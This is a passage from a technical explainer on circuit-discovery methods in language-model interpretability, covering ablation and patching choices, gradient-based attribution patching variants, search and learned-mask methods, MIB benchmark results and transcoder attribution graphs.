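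A bigger change of form, such as rewriting the sentence in the passive, usually changes the number of tokens, so token positions in the two prompts no longer match. *CircuitKIT* filters out such pairs. The researcher can instead trace each form separately and compare the circuits.

Using 500 name-task prompts and the logit difference, Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of replacing tokens and found that each missed heads that the other detected. When they swapped the second "John" for "Mary", they detected three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. When they replaced the first two names with random ones and kept the second "John", they detected all three name movers and both negative heads, but no S-inhibition heads.

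Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow contrasts for exploring, since these show what each component tracks. They recommend a wide range of prompts for confirming a finished circuit. The choice of contrast may matter less when several contrasts remove the same information. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compared four ways of altering the input to ESM-3, a protein language model, when tracing how the model identifies repeated sequences. The choice of method affected the size of the circuit more than the mechanism the circuit revealed.

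### Zero, mean and resampled ablation

Researchers can also remove a component's output without choosing a contrast prompt. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a reference set of prompts. Resampled ablation replaces it with the component's output on another prompt, so patching from a chosen contrast prompt is a controlled version of resampled ablation.

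The three can give very different scores. Suppose a head's signal is 7 on the original prompt, 5 on the other prompt and 6 on average, and each unit of signal adds 1 to the logit difference.

| Ablation | New signal | Drop in logit difference | What it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 7 | Everything the head sends |
| Mean | 6 | 1 | What sets this prompt apart from the average |
| Resampled | 5 | 2 | What sets this prompt apart from the other one |

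Five of the seven units lost under zero ablation are present on both prompts. The model may need them, but they don't explain why its answers to the two prompts differ.

Mean ablation depends on the reference set, just as patching depends on the contrast prompt. An average over name-task sentences keeps the information that a name comes next, while an average over random web text would remove most of it. The average may also be a value that later components never normally receive, such as 6 when the head always sends either 5 or 7. Conmy and colleagues prefer resampling for this reason, citing an argument that zeros and averages both take the model too far from activations it could really have. But with resampling, the score depends on which prompt supplied the value, so researchers usually average the score over many pairs.

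### Token replacement and Gaussian noise

Another way to make a contrast is to keep the words and add random noise to their embeddings. Earlier work on factual recall used this method, which needs no second sentence. Zhang and Nanda compared it with replacing the same tokens with similar ones. They scaled the noise to three times the standard deviation of the embeddings.

On the factual-recall task, they altered the subject of each prompt, either by adding noise or by replacing its tokens, and then restored GPT-2 XL's MLP outputs at the subject's last token. With noise, the effects peaked clearly around layer 16, which supported the earlier claim that these layers retrieve the fact. With token replacement, the peak almost disappeared. The peak was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement, depending on how many layers they restored together.

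The results on other tasks were less consistent:

- On the name task in GPT-2 small, measured by probability, replacement detected one name mover, three S-inhibition heads and no duplicate token heads. Noise detected no name movers, two S-inhibition heads and one duplicate token head.
- On the task with the years of a war, also in GPT-2 small, each method found five helpful heads by logit difference, with three in common. Earlier studies had already identified four of the five from replacement. Noise also flagged three heads as harmful.
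- On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, replacement gave the sharper peak, by up to a factor of four. On multiplication, the two methods nearly agreed.
- In a four-layer model that completes Python documentation, both methods found heads 3.0 and 3.6, which earlier work had identified as moving the answer to the last position.

Noise does not, therefore, always exaggerate how concentrated a computation is.

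Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise gives the model's layers inputs unlike any from training. They looked for signs of this in the name task. Head 0.10 normally helps by detecting the repeated name, but with noise it seemed to harm performance. On clean prompts the name movers gave Mary an average attention weight of 0.58. Replacement kept this pattern but swapped the two names' roles, while noise split the weight between Mary (0.26) and John (0.21). Restoring the values of the S-inhibition heads recovered the whole gap in logit difference after replacement (1.04 on the normalised scale) but only about half of it after noise (0.49).

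They call this evidence tentative, and the split attention is a weak part of it. Replacement makes Mary the repeated name, while noise leaves no clearly repeated name, so the two methods also remove different information. The name movers might also split their attention in an ordinary sentence where Alice gives the drink, so that sentence would be a fairer comparison for noise. The failed restoration is harder to explain this way, because both names are still in the prompt and the restored signal should point to Mary.

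Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens whenever possible, and adding noise only when no similar token of the same length exists. The noise also has to be strong enough. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the model can still give the right answer with slightly less noise than the original work used.

### Noising, denoising and two chains

The direction of patching also matters, because denoising (clean into contrast) tests what is sufficient and noising (contrast into clean) tests what is necessary.

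Suppose a model has two parallel chains, A → B → C and D → E → F, and gives the right answer only if C and F are both intact. The contrast prompt breaks both chains at their first steps, A and D.

| Components patched | Denoising | Noising |
|---|---|---|
| One, such as B | Answer still wrong | Answer lost |
| Two in the same chain, such as A and B | Answer still wrong | Answer lost |
| One in each chain, such as B and E | Answer restored | Answer lost |

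Noising one component at a time therefore finds all six, while denoising one at a time finds none. Denoising two at a time succeeds for nine of the 15 pairs. Denoising B and E is enough, for example, because B's clean output already contains A's contribution, and C recomputes its own output from B. But B and E are only a cross-section of the circuit, so a researcher who took them for the whole circuit would miss the other four components.

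If either chain were enough on its own, the results would be reversed. Testing one component at a time would find all six by denoising and none by noising. When the last step adds the two chains' contributions, denoising and noising agree. For example, if C adds 2 to the logit difference, restoring the first chain raises the difference by 2 and breaking that chain lowers it by 2.

Something like the two chains probably explains why Zhang and Nanda missed the S-inhibition heads when they replaced the first two names. To produce "Mary", the model needs both the name and the signal that points to its position. Zhang and Nanda patched by denoising, so restoring an S-inhibition head could direct the name movers to the right position, but the name there was now a random one. Wang and colleagues also replaced the names but did find these heads. They patched by noising, so "Mary" was still in the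 prompt and disrupting the signal lowered the score for "Mary".

Noising has the opposite weakness, because it understates a component's effect when backup heads take over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which later components compensated for about 70% of the loss, so noising would show only about 30% of the original component's effect. Running both noising and denoising takes twice as much compute, but a component that appears in only one of them is a useful clue to how the components combine.

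### One circuit for a task or for a single prompt

Most studies average each component's score over many prompts and build one circuit from the averages. Averaging reduces noise, and the resulting circuit describes how the model does a task in general. It doesn't explain why the model gave a particular answer to a particular question, which is often what a user wants to know.

Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, tried to find a circuit for each prompt separately. They first needed a reliable score. The usual one is the share of the gap between the two prompts that the circuit recovers:

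(T_circuit − T_contrast) / (T_model − T_contrast)

This score is often erratic on a single prompt. For one marketing question, the model's target was −0.04, the contrast value was −0.16 and the circuit's value was 0.10, which gives a score of 2.15. Wu and colleagues found the same problem on a sentence that tests subject-verb agreement. Their error measure, which is zero for a perfect circuit, was 0.27 with 31 edges and rose to about 80 as they added more edges. They attribute such extremes mainly to small gaps between the two prompts rather than to bad circuits.

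Wu and Barez instead use normalised deviation faithfulness, or NDF:

NDF = 1 − min(|T_model − T_circuit| / |T_model − T_contrast|, 1)

It penalises overshooting as much as undershooting and stays between 0 and 1, which prevents extreme values. But it doesn't solve the problem of small gaps. The marketing circuit was off by only 0.14, yet it scores 0, the same as a circuit that failed completely.

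They then search for a circuit in three steps:

1. Write up to nine paraphrases of the prompt.
2. Score every edge of the model on the original and on each paraphrase, using a fast gradient method.
3. Build a circuit of a fixed size from each set of scores, run them all on the original prompt and keep the one with the highest NDF.

They tested this on 1,000 name-task prompts in GPT-2 small. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 386,713 edges, they used 500 additions, 500 multiplications, 1,172 multiple-choice science questions from ARC Challenge, and nine subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On MMLU, circuits of 5,000 edges (1.3% of the total) had an average NDF of about 0.6. Without paraphrases, the same gradient method needed about 200,000 edges to do as well. Averaging the scores over the original and its paraphrases was no better than using the original alone.

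Keeping the best of ten circuits is bound to raise the score, so the gain needs a control. Luck alone doesn't explain it, because the best of ten random circuits stayed near 0.2 on MMLU astronomy until the circuits exceeded 50,000 edges. Part of the benefit does come from trying many similar circuits, since adding random noise to the original edge scores also produced some small, faithful circuits, but paraphrases worked better. On the name task, the "paraphrases" were other sentences from the dataset, so the winning circuit might come from a sentence about different people.

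Wu and Barez also checked whether the circuits for one prompt have a common core. For one name-task sentence, they compared seven circuits of about 500 edges each, one from the whole task and six from the sentence and its paraphrases. All seven shared 66 edges. More generally, 30% to 50% of the edges in a single-prompt circuit also appeared in the circuit for the task. The overlap is well above chance, but most of the remaining edges depend on the prompt or on how the search went.

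The contrast prompt also affects what the circuit contains. For multiple-choice questions, Wu and Barez kept the options and replaced the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" The circuit should then contain the edges that connect the question to the options. An existing benchmark instead changes the option labels from letters to numbers, and Wu and Barez argue that the resulting circuits mostly describe how the model matches labels.

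### When averaging hides separate routes

An average score over prompts is easy to interpret if the model handles every prompt in the same way, but otherwise it can hide the differences. If the model uses edge X on half of the prompts and edge Y on the other half, and each scores 2 when used and 0 otherwise, both average 1 and enter the circuit. The circuit then works on every prompt, but a reader could wrongly conclude that X and Y operate together, when the model never uses both on the same prompt. An edge that scores 2 on half of the prompts and −2 on the rest averages zero and drops out. An edge that scores 2 on only one prompt in 20 averages 0.1, so it probably drops out too.

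In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) deliberately produced the first of these effects. They mixed addition problems with an entity-binding task, in which the model must recall which object is in which box, and searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
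|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit did at least as well as each specialised one, so you couldn't tell from its faithfulness that it combined two mechanisms. Of its edges, 28% appeared in both specialised circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the boxes circuit.

The same thing can happen within one task. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or kind of item, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. Across three models and 136 pairs of variants, the circuits worked in both directions for 43 pairs, in one direction for 86 and in neither for seven. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. A one-way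 result may only mean that the harder variant needs extra steps. The seven pairs with no transfer are better evidence of separate mechanisms.

Wu and colleagues found a sharper division in GPT-2 small when they traced 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts one at a time. The circuits split by template into two groups with almost no edges in common. In one case, patching a circuit from one prompt to encourage plural verbs on another made the model favour singular verbs instead. They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because a task can be phrased in countless ways. That is a strong conclusion to draw from small models and a few templates. Rai and colleagues, by contrast, found that all their variants of one task, completing a repeated sequence, shared a circuit well enough for it to transfer in both directions.

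Rai and colleagues propose instead to group the prompts before averaging. They score every edge on each prompt, cluster prompts with similar scores, and find one circuit per cluster. This separated different tasks completely. For the seven pairs of variants with no transfer, it put most prompts from the two variants into different clusters. The circuits clearly covered different variants in four of the seven pairs, compared with two under random grouping. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. A researcher who knows which template produced each prompt can more simply find a circuit for each template, test it on the others, and average only over templates whose circuits work on each other's prompts.

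## Tracing back from the target with gradients

To group prompts by how the model handles them, a researcher needs a score for every edge on every prompt. In GPT-2 small, activation patching would take 32 million forward passes for 1,000 prompts, one for each edge on each prompt, and larger models have many more edges. Gradients can estimate all the scores for a prompt with only a few passes.

### One backward pass for every component

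Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, treats a patch as a small change to one activation and estimates its effect with a straight line. Let a be the output of one component, and let T(a) be the target when the component outputs a and everything after it responds. The first-order Taylor expansion around the clean run is

T(a_contrast) ≈ T(a_clean) + (a_contrast − a_clean) · ∂T/∂a

where ∂T/∂a is the gradient on the clean run. The estimated effect of the patch is therefore

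score = (a_contrast − a_clean) · ∂T/∂a

For an attention head, both factors are vectors and the dot is a dot product. A negative score means that the patch would lower the target, so the component helps on the clean prompt. The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store every component's output.
2. Do the same for the contrast prompt.
3. Run backpropagation from the target on the clean run and store the gradient at every component.
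4. Multiply the difference between the two outputs by the gradient, for each component.

Backpropagation passes through every component, so step 3 yields all the gradients at once. A backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so together with the two forward passes, the total is equivalent to about four forward passes, however many components there are. Patching every head of GPT-2 XL separately at each position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 passes, and Nanda estimates that using gradients reduces the compute by a factor of 30,000. Dividing the model more finely greatly increases the number of patches. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neurons to patch in Chinchilla 70B for one prompt of 1,024 tokens.

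These formulas estimate the effect of noising. Nanda's version estimates the effect of denoising by multiplying the gradient on the contrast run by the clean output minus the contrast output.

The choice of target affects how accurate the estimate is. Take the earlier example with three possible tokens, where M adds 2 to Mary's logit and N adds 3 to the logits of both names, and suppose that the contrast prompt reduces either contribution to zero. If the target is the logit difference, the estimates are −2 for M and 0 for N, which are the true effects. If the target is Mary's probability, the estimate for M is −0.45, which is still about right, but the estimate for N is −0.18, when removing N lowers the probability by 0.42. Probability, unlike the logit difference, is a nonlinear function of the logits, so a linear estimate can be far off even without any error from the model's own nonlinearities.

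Nanda found the approximation decent for small activations, such as the output of one head, and bad for large ones, such as the whole residual stream at a position. Kramár and colleagues similarly recommend gradient estimates for neurons and heads, and ordinary patching for whole layers when the number of runs is manageable. Scores within a layer add up, so a layer's attention score is the sum of its heads' scores. This doesn't hold across layers, because a head in layer 8 may be passing on what a head in layer 7 wrote.

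Both papers treat attribution patching as a filter. The researcher ranks the components by their estimated effects and then actually patches the top ones. Patching reveals which of those components had scores that were too high, but it can't reveal a component whose score was wrongly close to zero, because the researcher never patches it. Most of the improvements to the method are meant to reduce this second kind of error.

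### From components to edges

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, extended the method to edges. The score of the edge from component u to a later component v is

score(u → v) = (u_contrast − u_clean) · ∂T/∂(input of v)

The input of v is the sum of the outputs that feed into it, so a change in u's output changes that input by the same amount. Every edge into v therefore shares one gradient, and a single backward pass still gives the gradients for the whole graph. Syed and colleagues call this edge attribution patching, or EAP. They average each edge's absolute score over many pairs of prompts and keep the k edges with the highest averages. Taking absolute values before averaging prevents an edge's positive and negative effects on different prompts from cancelling out.

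They measured how well EAP recovered the circuits that researchers had found by hand for the name task, the war-years task, and completing Python documentation. EAP did better than ACDC, Conmy and colleagues' search algorithm, on two of the three tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence did better on the third.

EAP succeeds despite inaccurate estimates. On the documentation task, its scores explained only 27% of the variance in the true patching effects and tended to be about twice as large as those effects. Syed and colleagues examined the worst cases by gradually moving an edge from its clean value to its contrast value. The logit difference changed steeply at first and then flattened out, so extrapolating from the initial slope overestimated the effect.

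Agreement with circuits found by hand is also a weak test, because a circuit can contain nearly all the right components and still fail if it lacks one essential connection. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) took the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the name circuit found by hand. Its faithfulness was 0%, while the equivalent circuit for the years task reached 51%.

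### Targets with no gradient

KL divergence is a reasonable target for activation patching, but EAP can't use it. Let P be the model's distribution on the clean run and Q the distribution after an intervention. The gradient of the KL divergence with respect to the logit of token t is

∂KL/∂z(t) = Q(t) − P(t)

The clean run has no intervention, so Q equals P and the gradient is zero for every token. By the chain rule, the gradient is also zero at every component, which makes every score zero. In the three-token example, removing N causes a KL divergence of 0.73, the largest of the four components. EAP would still give N a score of zero, the same as D, which writes nothing to the logits. This happens because KL divergence has its minimum at the clean run, and the gradient at a minimum is zero however steeply the function rises further away.

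Methods avoid the problem by changing either the target or the run on which they take the gradient. Syed and colleagues change the target to each task's own measure, such as the logit difference. Kramár and colleagues also take the gradient on the clean run, with the negative log-probability of the answer as their target. Its gradient with respect to the answer's logit is P(a) − 1, which is zero only if the model is certain of the answer. But when the answer has a probability of 0.99, the gradient is −0.01. On a single prompt, this shrinks all the scores together and barely changes their ranking, but in an average over prompts, those on which the model is most confident count for little.

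The alternative is to keep KL divergence but take the gradient at a different point, such as the run in which M contributes nothing. In that run, Mary's probability is 0.212 instead of 0.665, so the gradient at her logit is −0.453. Restoring M adds 2 to that logit, which gives an estimated change in KL divergence of −0.91. The true change is −0.47, so the estimate is poor, but it does show that M has an effect. Taking gradients at several points between the two runs, as Hanna and colleagues do, also works.

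| Method | Where it takes the gradient | With KL divergence as the target |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching as Nanda wrote it | Contrast run | Usable |
| EAP | Clean run | Every score is zero |
| Method of Kramár and colleagues | Clean run | Every score is zero |
| Method of Hanna and colleagues | Several blends of the two inputs, including the clean one | Usable, though the clean point adds nothing |

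### Saturation

A gradient can also vanish inside the model even when the target is well-behaved. Suppose an attention head splits its attention between two positions, "Mary" and "John", and moving all the weight from John to Mary raises the logit difference by 4. If s is Mary's attention score minus John's, the weight on Mary is 1/(1 + e^−s).

On the clean run s is 6, and the weight on Mary is 0.998. On the contrast run s is −2, and the weight is 0.119. Patching in the contrast score therefore changes the logit difference by 4 × (0.119 − 0.998) = −3.51. But at s = 6 the softmax is nearly flat. The slope of the weight is 0.998 × 0.002, or about 0.0025, and the estimate is

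(−2 − 6) × 0.0025 × 4 ≈ −0.08

This is about a fortieth of the true effect, so a researcher who ranked components by their scores would overlook the signal that determines where this head attends. The error grows as a head's attention concentrates on one position. Using the gradient on the contrast run gives −3.36 here, because the softmax is still steep at s = −2. If the contrast score were −6, the softmax would be flat at both ends and either gradient would miss the effect.

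### Integrated gradients

Hanna and colleagues' remedy is to average the gradient over a path between the two runs, a technique known as integrated gradients. They call the result EAP-IG. If x stands for the token embeddings of a prompt, the score of an edge is

score(u → v) = (u_contrast − u_clean) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂T/∂(input of v), for k = 1 to m

where the k-th gradient comes from running the model on the blended input x_contrast + (k/m)(x_clean − x_contrast). With m = 1 the only point is the clean run, and the formula reduces to EAP. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5, which makes the method about five times slower than EAP but still independent of the number of edges.

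The attention example shows what the averaging does. For simplicity, let s itself move in five equal steps from −2 to 6.

| Way of scoring the change in s | Result |
|---|---|
| Actual patching | −3.51 |
| Gradient on the clean run | −0.08 |
| Average of the clean and contrast gradients | −1.72 |
| Integrated gradients, five steps | −3.11 |

The steep part of the softmax now contributes, and most of the effect reappears.

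Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They built each circuit by tracing back from the output, starting with only the logits. Each step added the edge with the largest absolute score among those leading into a node already in the circuit. Taking the highest-scoring edges overall instead often left nodes with no input or no route to the output.

EAP-IG, with the task's own measure as its target, matched or beat EAP on all six tasks. The gap in faithfulness was small for the years task, at least 0.2 for naming a capital's country, and larger still for subject-verb agreement and naming a word's category. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits were useless below 1,000 edges because EAP scored the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP block too low. But neither gradient method did well on the name task. With the logit difference as the target, the faithfulness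 of circuits from actual patching quickly rose above 0.8, while that of circuits from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at 0.6.

The improvement is harder to explain than the attention example suggests. EAP-IG's estimates of the true patching effects weren't consistently more accurate than EAP's, and its ranking of all the edges was further from the true one. EAP-IG was better only at picking out the top few dozen edges, which seem to matter most for faithfulness. Averaging the gradients on the clean and contrast runs did as well as EAP-IG on five of the six tasks, so the points in between may contribute less than one would expect.

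The blends may also be unreliable. An embedding halfway between "John" and "Mary" isn't a word, and Syed and colleagues suspect that such blends are abnormal inputs, since their worst errors all involved edges from the embeddings. Marks and colleagues developed a related version of the method for sparse features, which blends the activations one layer at a time instead of blending the inputs. The computation it requires grows with the number of layers. In Hanna and colleagues' tests, it performed about as well as blending the inputs.

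### The corrections in AtP\*

Kramár and colleagues deal with saturation more directly. The softmax is cheap to compute, so there is no need to approximate it. To score a query, their method computes the attention weights that the contrast query would produce with the clean keys, and uses a gradient only for what follows:

score = (A_patched − A_clean) · ∂T/∂A

where A is the head's vector of attention weights. A key affects every query that can attend to its position, so its score is the sum of this expression over those queries. In the attention example the correction gives exactly −3.51, because everything after the softmax is linear there. The corrections for all queries and keys together cost less than two forward passes.

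A different error occurs when a component affects the target by two routes that nearly cancel. Suppose that a head's direct effect on the output is −3 and that a later layer compensates with +2.5, for a true total of −0.5. If the gradient overestimates the compensation by a fifth, the two estimates are −3 and +3, and the head scores zero. Kramár and colleagues' solution, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's L layers, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and combines the absolute results:

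score = 1/(L − 1) · Σ_ℓ |(a_contrast − a_clean) · ∂T_ℓ/∂a|

Here ∂T_ℓ/∂a is the gradient with layer ℓ blocked. The divisor is L − 1 because blocking the head's own layer removes its whole effect. In a 12-layer model, blocking the compensating layer leaves −3 and the other passes give 0, so the head scores 3/11, or 0.27. This score is still too low, but it no longer makes the head look irrelevant.

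AtP\* combines the two corrections. Kramár and colleagues tested it on Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters by counting the forward passes needed to find and confirm the components with the largest true effects. When they traced how Pythia-12B names a city's country, many of the components that plain attribution patching missed were queries and keys, and recomputing the softmax recovered most of them. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to depend on the prompt. They recommend AtP\* for a single pair of prompts. For many pairs, they recommend the softmax correction alone for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons.

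They also provide a check for components that the ranking may have missed. The researcher sets aside the top components and patches random subsets of the rest. Comparing the subsets that include a given component with those that don't gives a statistical upper limit on its effect. If the limit is low for all the remaining components, the ranking has probably not missed any with a large effect.

### Search and learned masks

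All the methods so far score each edge as if every other edge stayed in place. This fails when edges can substitute for each other. If either of two edges can carry a signal on its own, even exact noising scores both at zero, and a circuit built from those scores loses that signal.

ACDC tests each edge in the graph that remains after the earlier removals. It starts with the full graph, works from the output towards the input, and removes an edge for good if

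KL(full model ‖ circuit without the edge) − KL(full model ‖ current circuit) < τ

where τ is a threshold that the researcher sets. With X and Y, it removes whichever it tests first and then finds that it needs the other. The resulting circuit works, but it shows just one of the two routes, and the order of testing decides which. Conmy and colleagues report one experiment in which the order did change the result. ACDC can use KL divergence because it measures the effect of actually removing an edge and never takes a gradient. The price is a forward pass for every test. Syed and colleagues suggest running EAP first and ACDC on what is left, and on the documentation task this recovered the known circuit better than EAP alone.

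Another approach is to optimise all the edges together. Edge Pruning, which Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues introduced in 2024, belongs to a family of methods that learn a mask. Each edge gets a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the clean signal it carries, and the contrast signal makes up the rest. Training usually minimises

KL(full model ‖ masked model) + λ · (sum of the mask values)

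where λ sets the penalty for keeping edges. After training, the researcher rounds each value to 0 or 1. With every mask value at 1, the KL term has no gradient, for the same reason as in EAP. The penalty does have one, so it pushes the values down until the KL term starts to resist. A mask can learn that X and Y are interchangeable, but the penalty then favours dropping one of them, so it may give as incomplete an account as ACDC.

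The methods also differ in their usual targets. EAP ranks edges by their estimated effect on a task measure such as the logit difference. ACDC and most learned masks are designed to preserve the model's full output distribution, so they have to keep components like N.

### Results on the MIB benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared many of these methods under the same conditions in *MIB*. Their benchmark has four tasks: the name task, addition and subtraction of numbers up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and ARC science questions in an easy and a harder set. They tested GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, each on the tasks it can do. They left Qwen and Gemma out of arithmetic because both split numbers into digits, so the answer often spans several tokens.

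The benchmark fixes the target for every method. It is the difference between the logits of the correct answer to the prompt and the correct answer to its contrast prompt. Faithfulness, f, is the share of the gap between the two runs that a circuit recovers, as in the usual formula. Mueller and colleagues measure f for circuits of up to ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and summarise it in two ways:

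- The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the average of |1 − f| over all sizes, and 0 is best. They select the edges with the largest absolute scores, so edges that work against the answer can stay in.
- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the average of f, and higher is better. They select the edges with the highest positive scores, so the circuit can outperform the model.

The table gives the CMD for some of the methods and tasks. UGS (uniform gradient sampling) is a learned mask that minimises KL divergence with a penalty for size. Dashes mark combinations that needed too much compute to run.

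| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen | Colours, Qwen | Arithmetic, Llama | ARC easy, Llama | ARC harder, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
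| UGS | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – | – | – |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with blended inputs performs best on average, with the other gradient methods and UGS close behind. Its advantage over plain EAP is uneven on CMD, where it is large for names in Qwen but absent or slightly negative in several other columns. CPR separates the two more clearly. For names in Qwen, EAP scores 0.26, no better than random edges at 0.28, while EAP-IG scores 1.63. A value that far above 1 means the circuits exaggerate the model's preference for the right answer, so it indicates strong positive edges rather than faithfulness to the model.

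Averaging over sizes also hides how well small circuits perform, which is what most researchers care about. The average is taken over the share of edges, so circuits with less than 10% of the edges make up only a tenth of it. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at 2% of the edges and everything at 5% would still have a CMD of about 0.03, the score that four methods share in the first column. Hanna and colleagues aim for circuits with 1% to 2% of the edges, and the four methods could differ a lot at that size.

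Exact patching does worse than EAP on Qwen (0.49 against 0.15), which is surprising because EAP only approximates it. Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is so slow, which may explain the result. They also point out that it scores each edge separately, and that such scores may not predict the effect of removing many edges at once. Separate scoring can't be the cause alone, though, because EAP does the same.

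They also trained a small model to solve the name task with a circuit they specified, so they knew the right edges in advance. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, blending activations scored 0.81, EAP 0.73, blending inputs 0.71 and exact patching 0.28. These results come from a single artificial model and rank the methods differently from the table, so they are not enough to choose between the gradient methods.

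Other choices made a bigger difference than the type of gradient. Scoring edges against the average activation instead of a contrast prompt raised EAP's CMD for names in GPT-2 from 0.03 to 0.29, although the test uses contrast prompts and so favours methods that do the same. Scoring nodes instead of edges raised it to 0.38. Each node was a single dimension of a component's output, and it counted towards the circuit's size as a share of all that component's outgoing edges. Mueller and colleagues think node circuits do poorly because this keeps them from being as sparse as circuits built from single edges. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a later competition on the benchmark, reports particularly good results from combining several methods and from filtering out components whose effects were unstable.

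## Attribution graphs that start from the next token

Most of the traces so far treat an MLP block as a single node. They can show that a block matters for choosing "Mary", but not what it computes. Looking at its neurons one by one often doesn't help, because many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) breaks the MLP blocks down into features instead. The method, developed at the AI company Anthropic, produces an attribution graph from a single prompt, without a contrast prompt. The graph's nodes are tokens and features, and each edge gives the linear effect of one node on another. The method traces back from the model's most likely next tokens.

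### Replacing the MLP blocks with features

The method first requires a transcoder, an auxiliary model that learns to reproduce an MLP block's output from its input. It has far more features than the block has neurons, but only a few are active on any token. In the cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues use, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

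a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ_k W_dec(k → ℓ) · a(k), for k = 1 to ℓ

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) holds the activations of that layer's features, and ŷ(ℓ) is the reconstructed MLP output. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Each feature has one encoder vector, which determines what it responds to, and a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive.

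Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest had 10 million features for the research model and 30 million for Haiku. On average, 88 features were active per token in the research model, with a reconstruction error of 11.5%. In Haiku, 235 features were active per token, with an error of 21.7%.

A cross-layer transcoder makes the graphs shorter because its features write to several layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a transcoder trained separately for each layer gives a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaces them with features in layer 1. In one comparison, it shortened the average input-to-output path from 3.7 steps to 2.3. But the longer graph also shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the shorter one leaves out. The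 shorter graph is easier to read, but it is less accurate if the model really does use this reinforcement.

### The local replacement model

Replacing every MLP block with the transcoder changes the model's output because the reconstruction errors build up. For the research model, the largest transcoder preserved the top prediction on 50% of prompts. The test was fairly demanding because it used only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence.

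To study a single prompt more accurately, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and store its MLP outputs, attention weights and normalisation denominators.
2. Replace each MLP output with the transcoder's reconstruction.
3. Add an error term at every layer and position, equal to the true MLP output minus the reconstruction.
4. Hold the attention weights and normalisation denominators at their stored values.

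The error terms make every activation and logit identical to the original model's on this prompt. They would do this even with a very bad transcoder, so the match is no evidence that the two models work in the same way. Freezing attention and normalisation removes all the nonlinearities between one feature and the next, leaving only the features' own thresholds.

### What an edge measures

The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

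edge(s → t) = a_s × w(s → t)

where a_s is the activation of s on this prompt and w(s → t) is a "virtual weight". It is virtual because the original model has no single parameter that corresponds to it. It adds up every route from s to t that doesn't pass through another feature:

w(s → t) = Σ_ℓ d_s(ℓ)ᵀ · J(ℓ) · e_t

The sum runs over the layers that s writes to before t reads. The vector d_s(ℓ) is what s writes at layer ℓ per unit of activation, and e_t is the encoder vector of t. The matrix J(ℓ) describes how the vector changes between where s writes it and where t reads it, either along the residual stream or through attention heads. Each head on the route multiplies the vector by its value and output matrices and by its frozen attention weight.

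In an invented example from the name task, a feature at "Mary" has an activation of 5, and the target is Mary's logit. One head gives "Mary" an attention weight of 0.6 and turns each unit of the feature into 1 unit of the logit. A second head has a weight of 0.5 and turns each unit into 0.4 units. The virtual weight is 0.6 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8, and the edge is 5 × 0.8 = 4. The edge would be smaller if either head had attended elsewhere, but the graph treats the attention weights as given. S-inhibition heads work by changing where other heads attend, so the graph would leave out most of what they do.

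A feature's input before thresholding is the sum of its incoming edges. One backward pass from the feature computes all of these edges, so the compute required grows with the number of active features.

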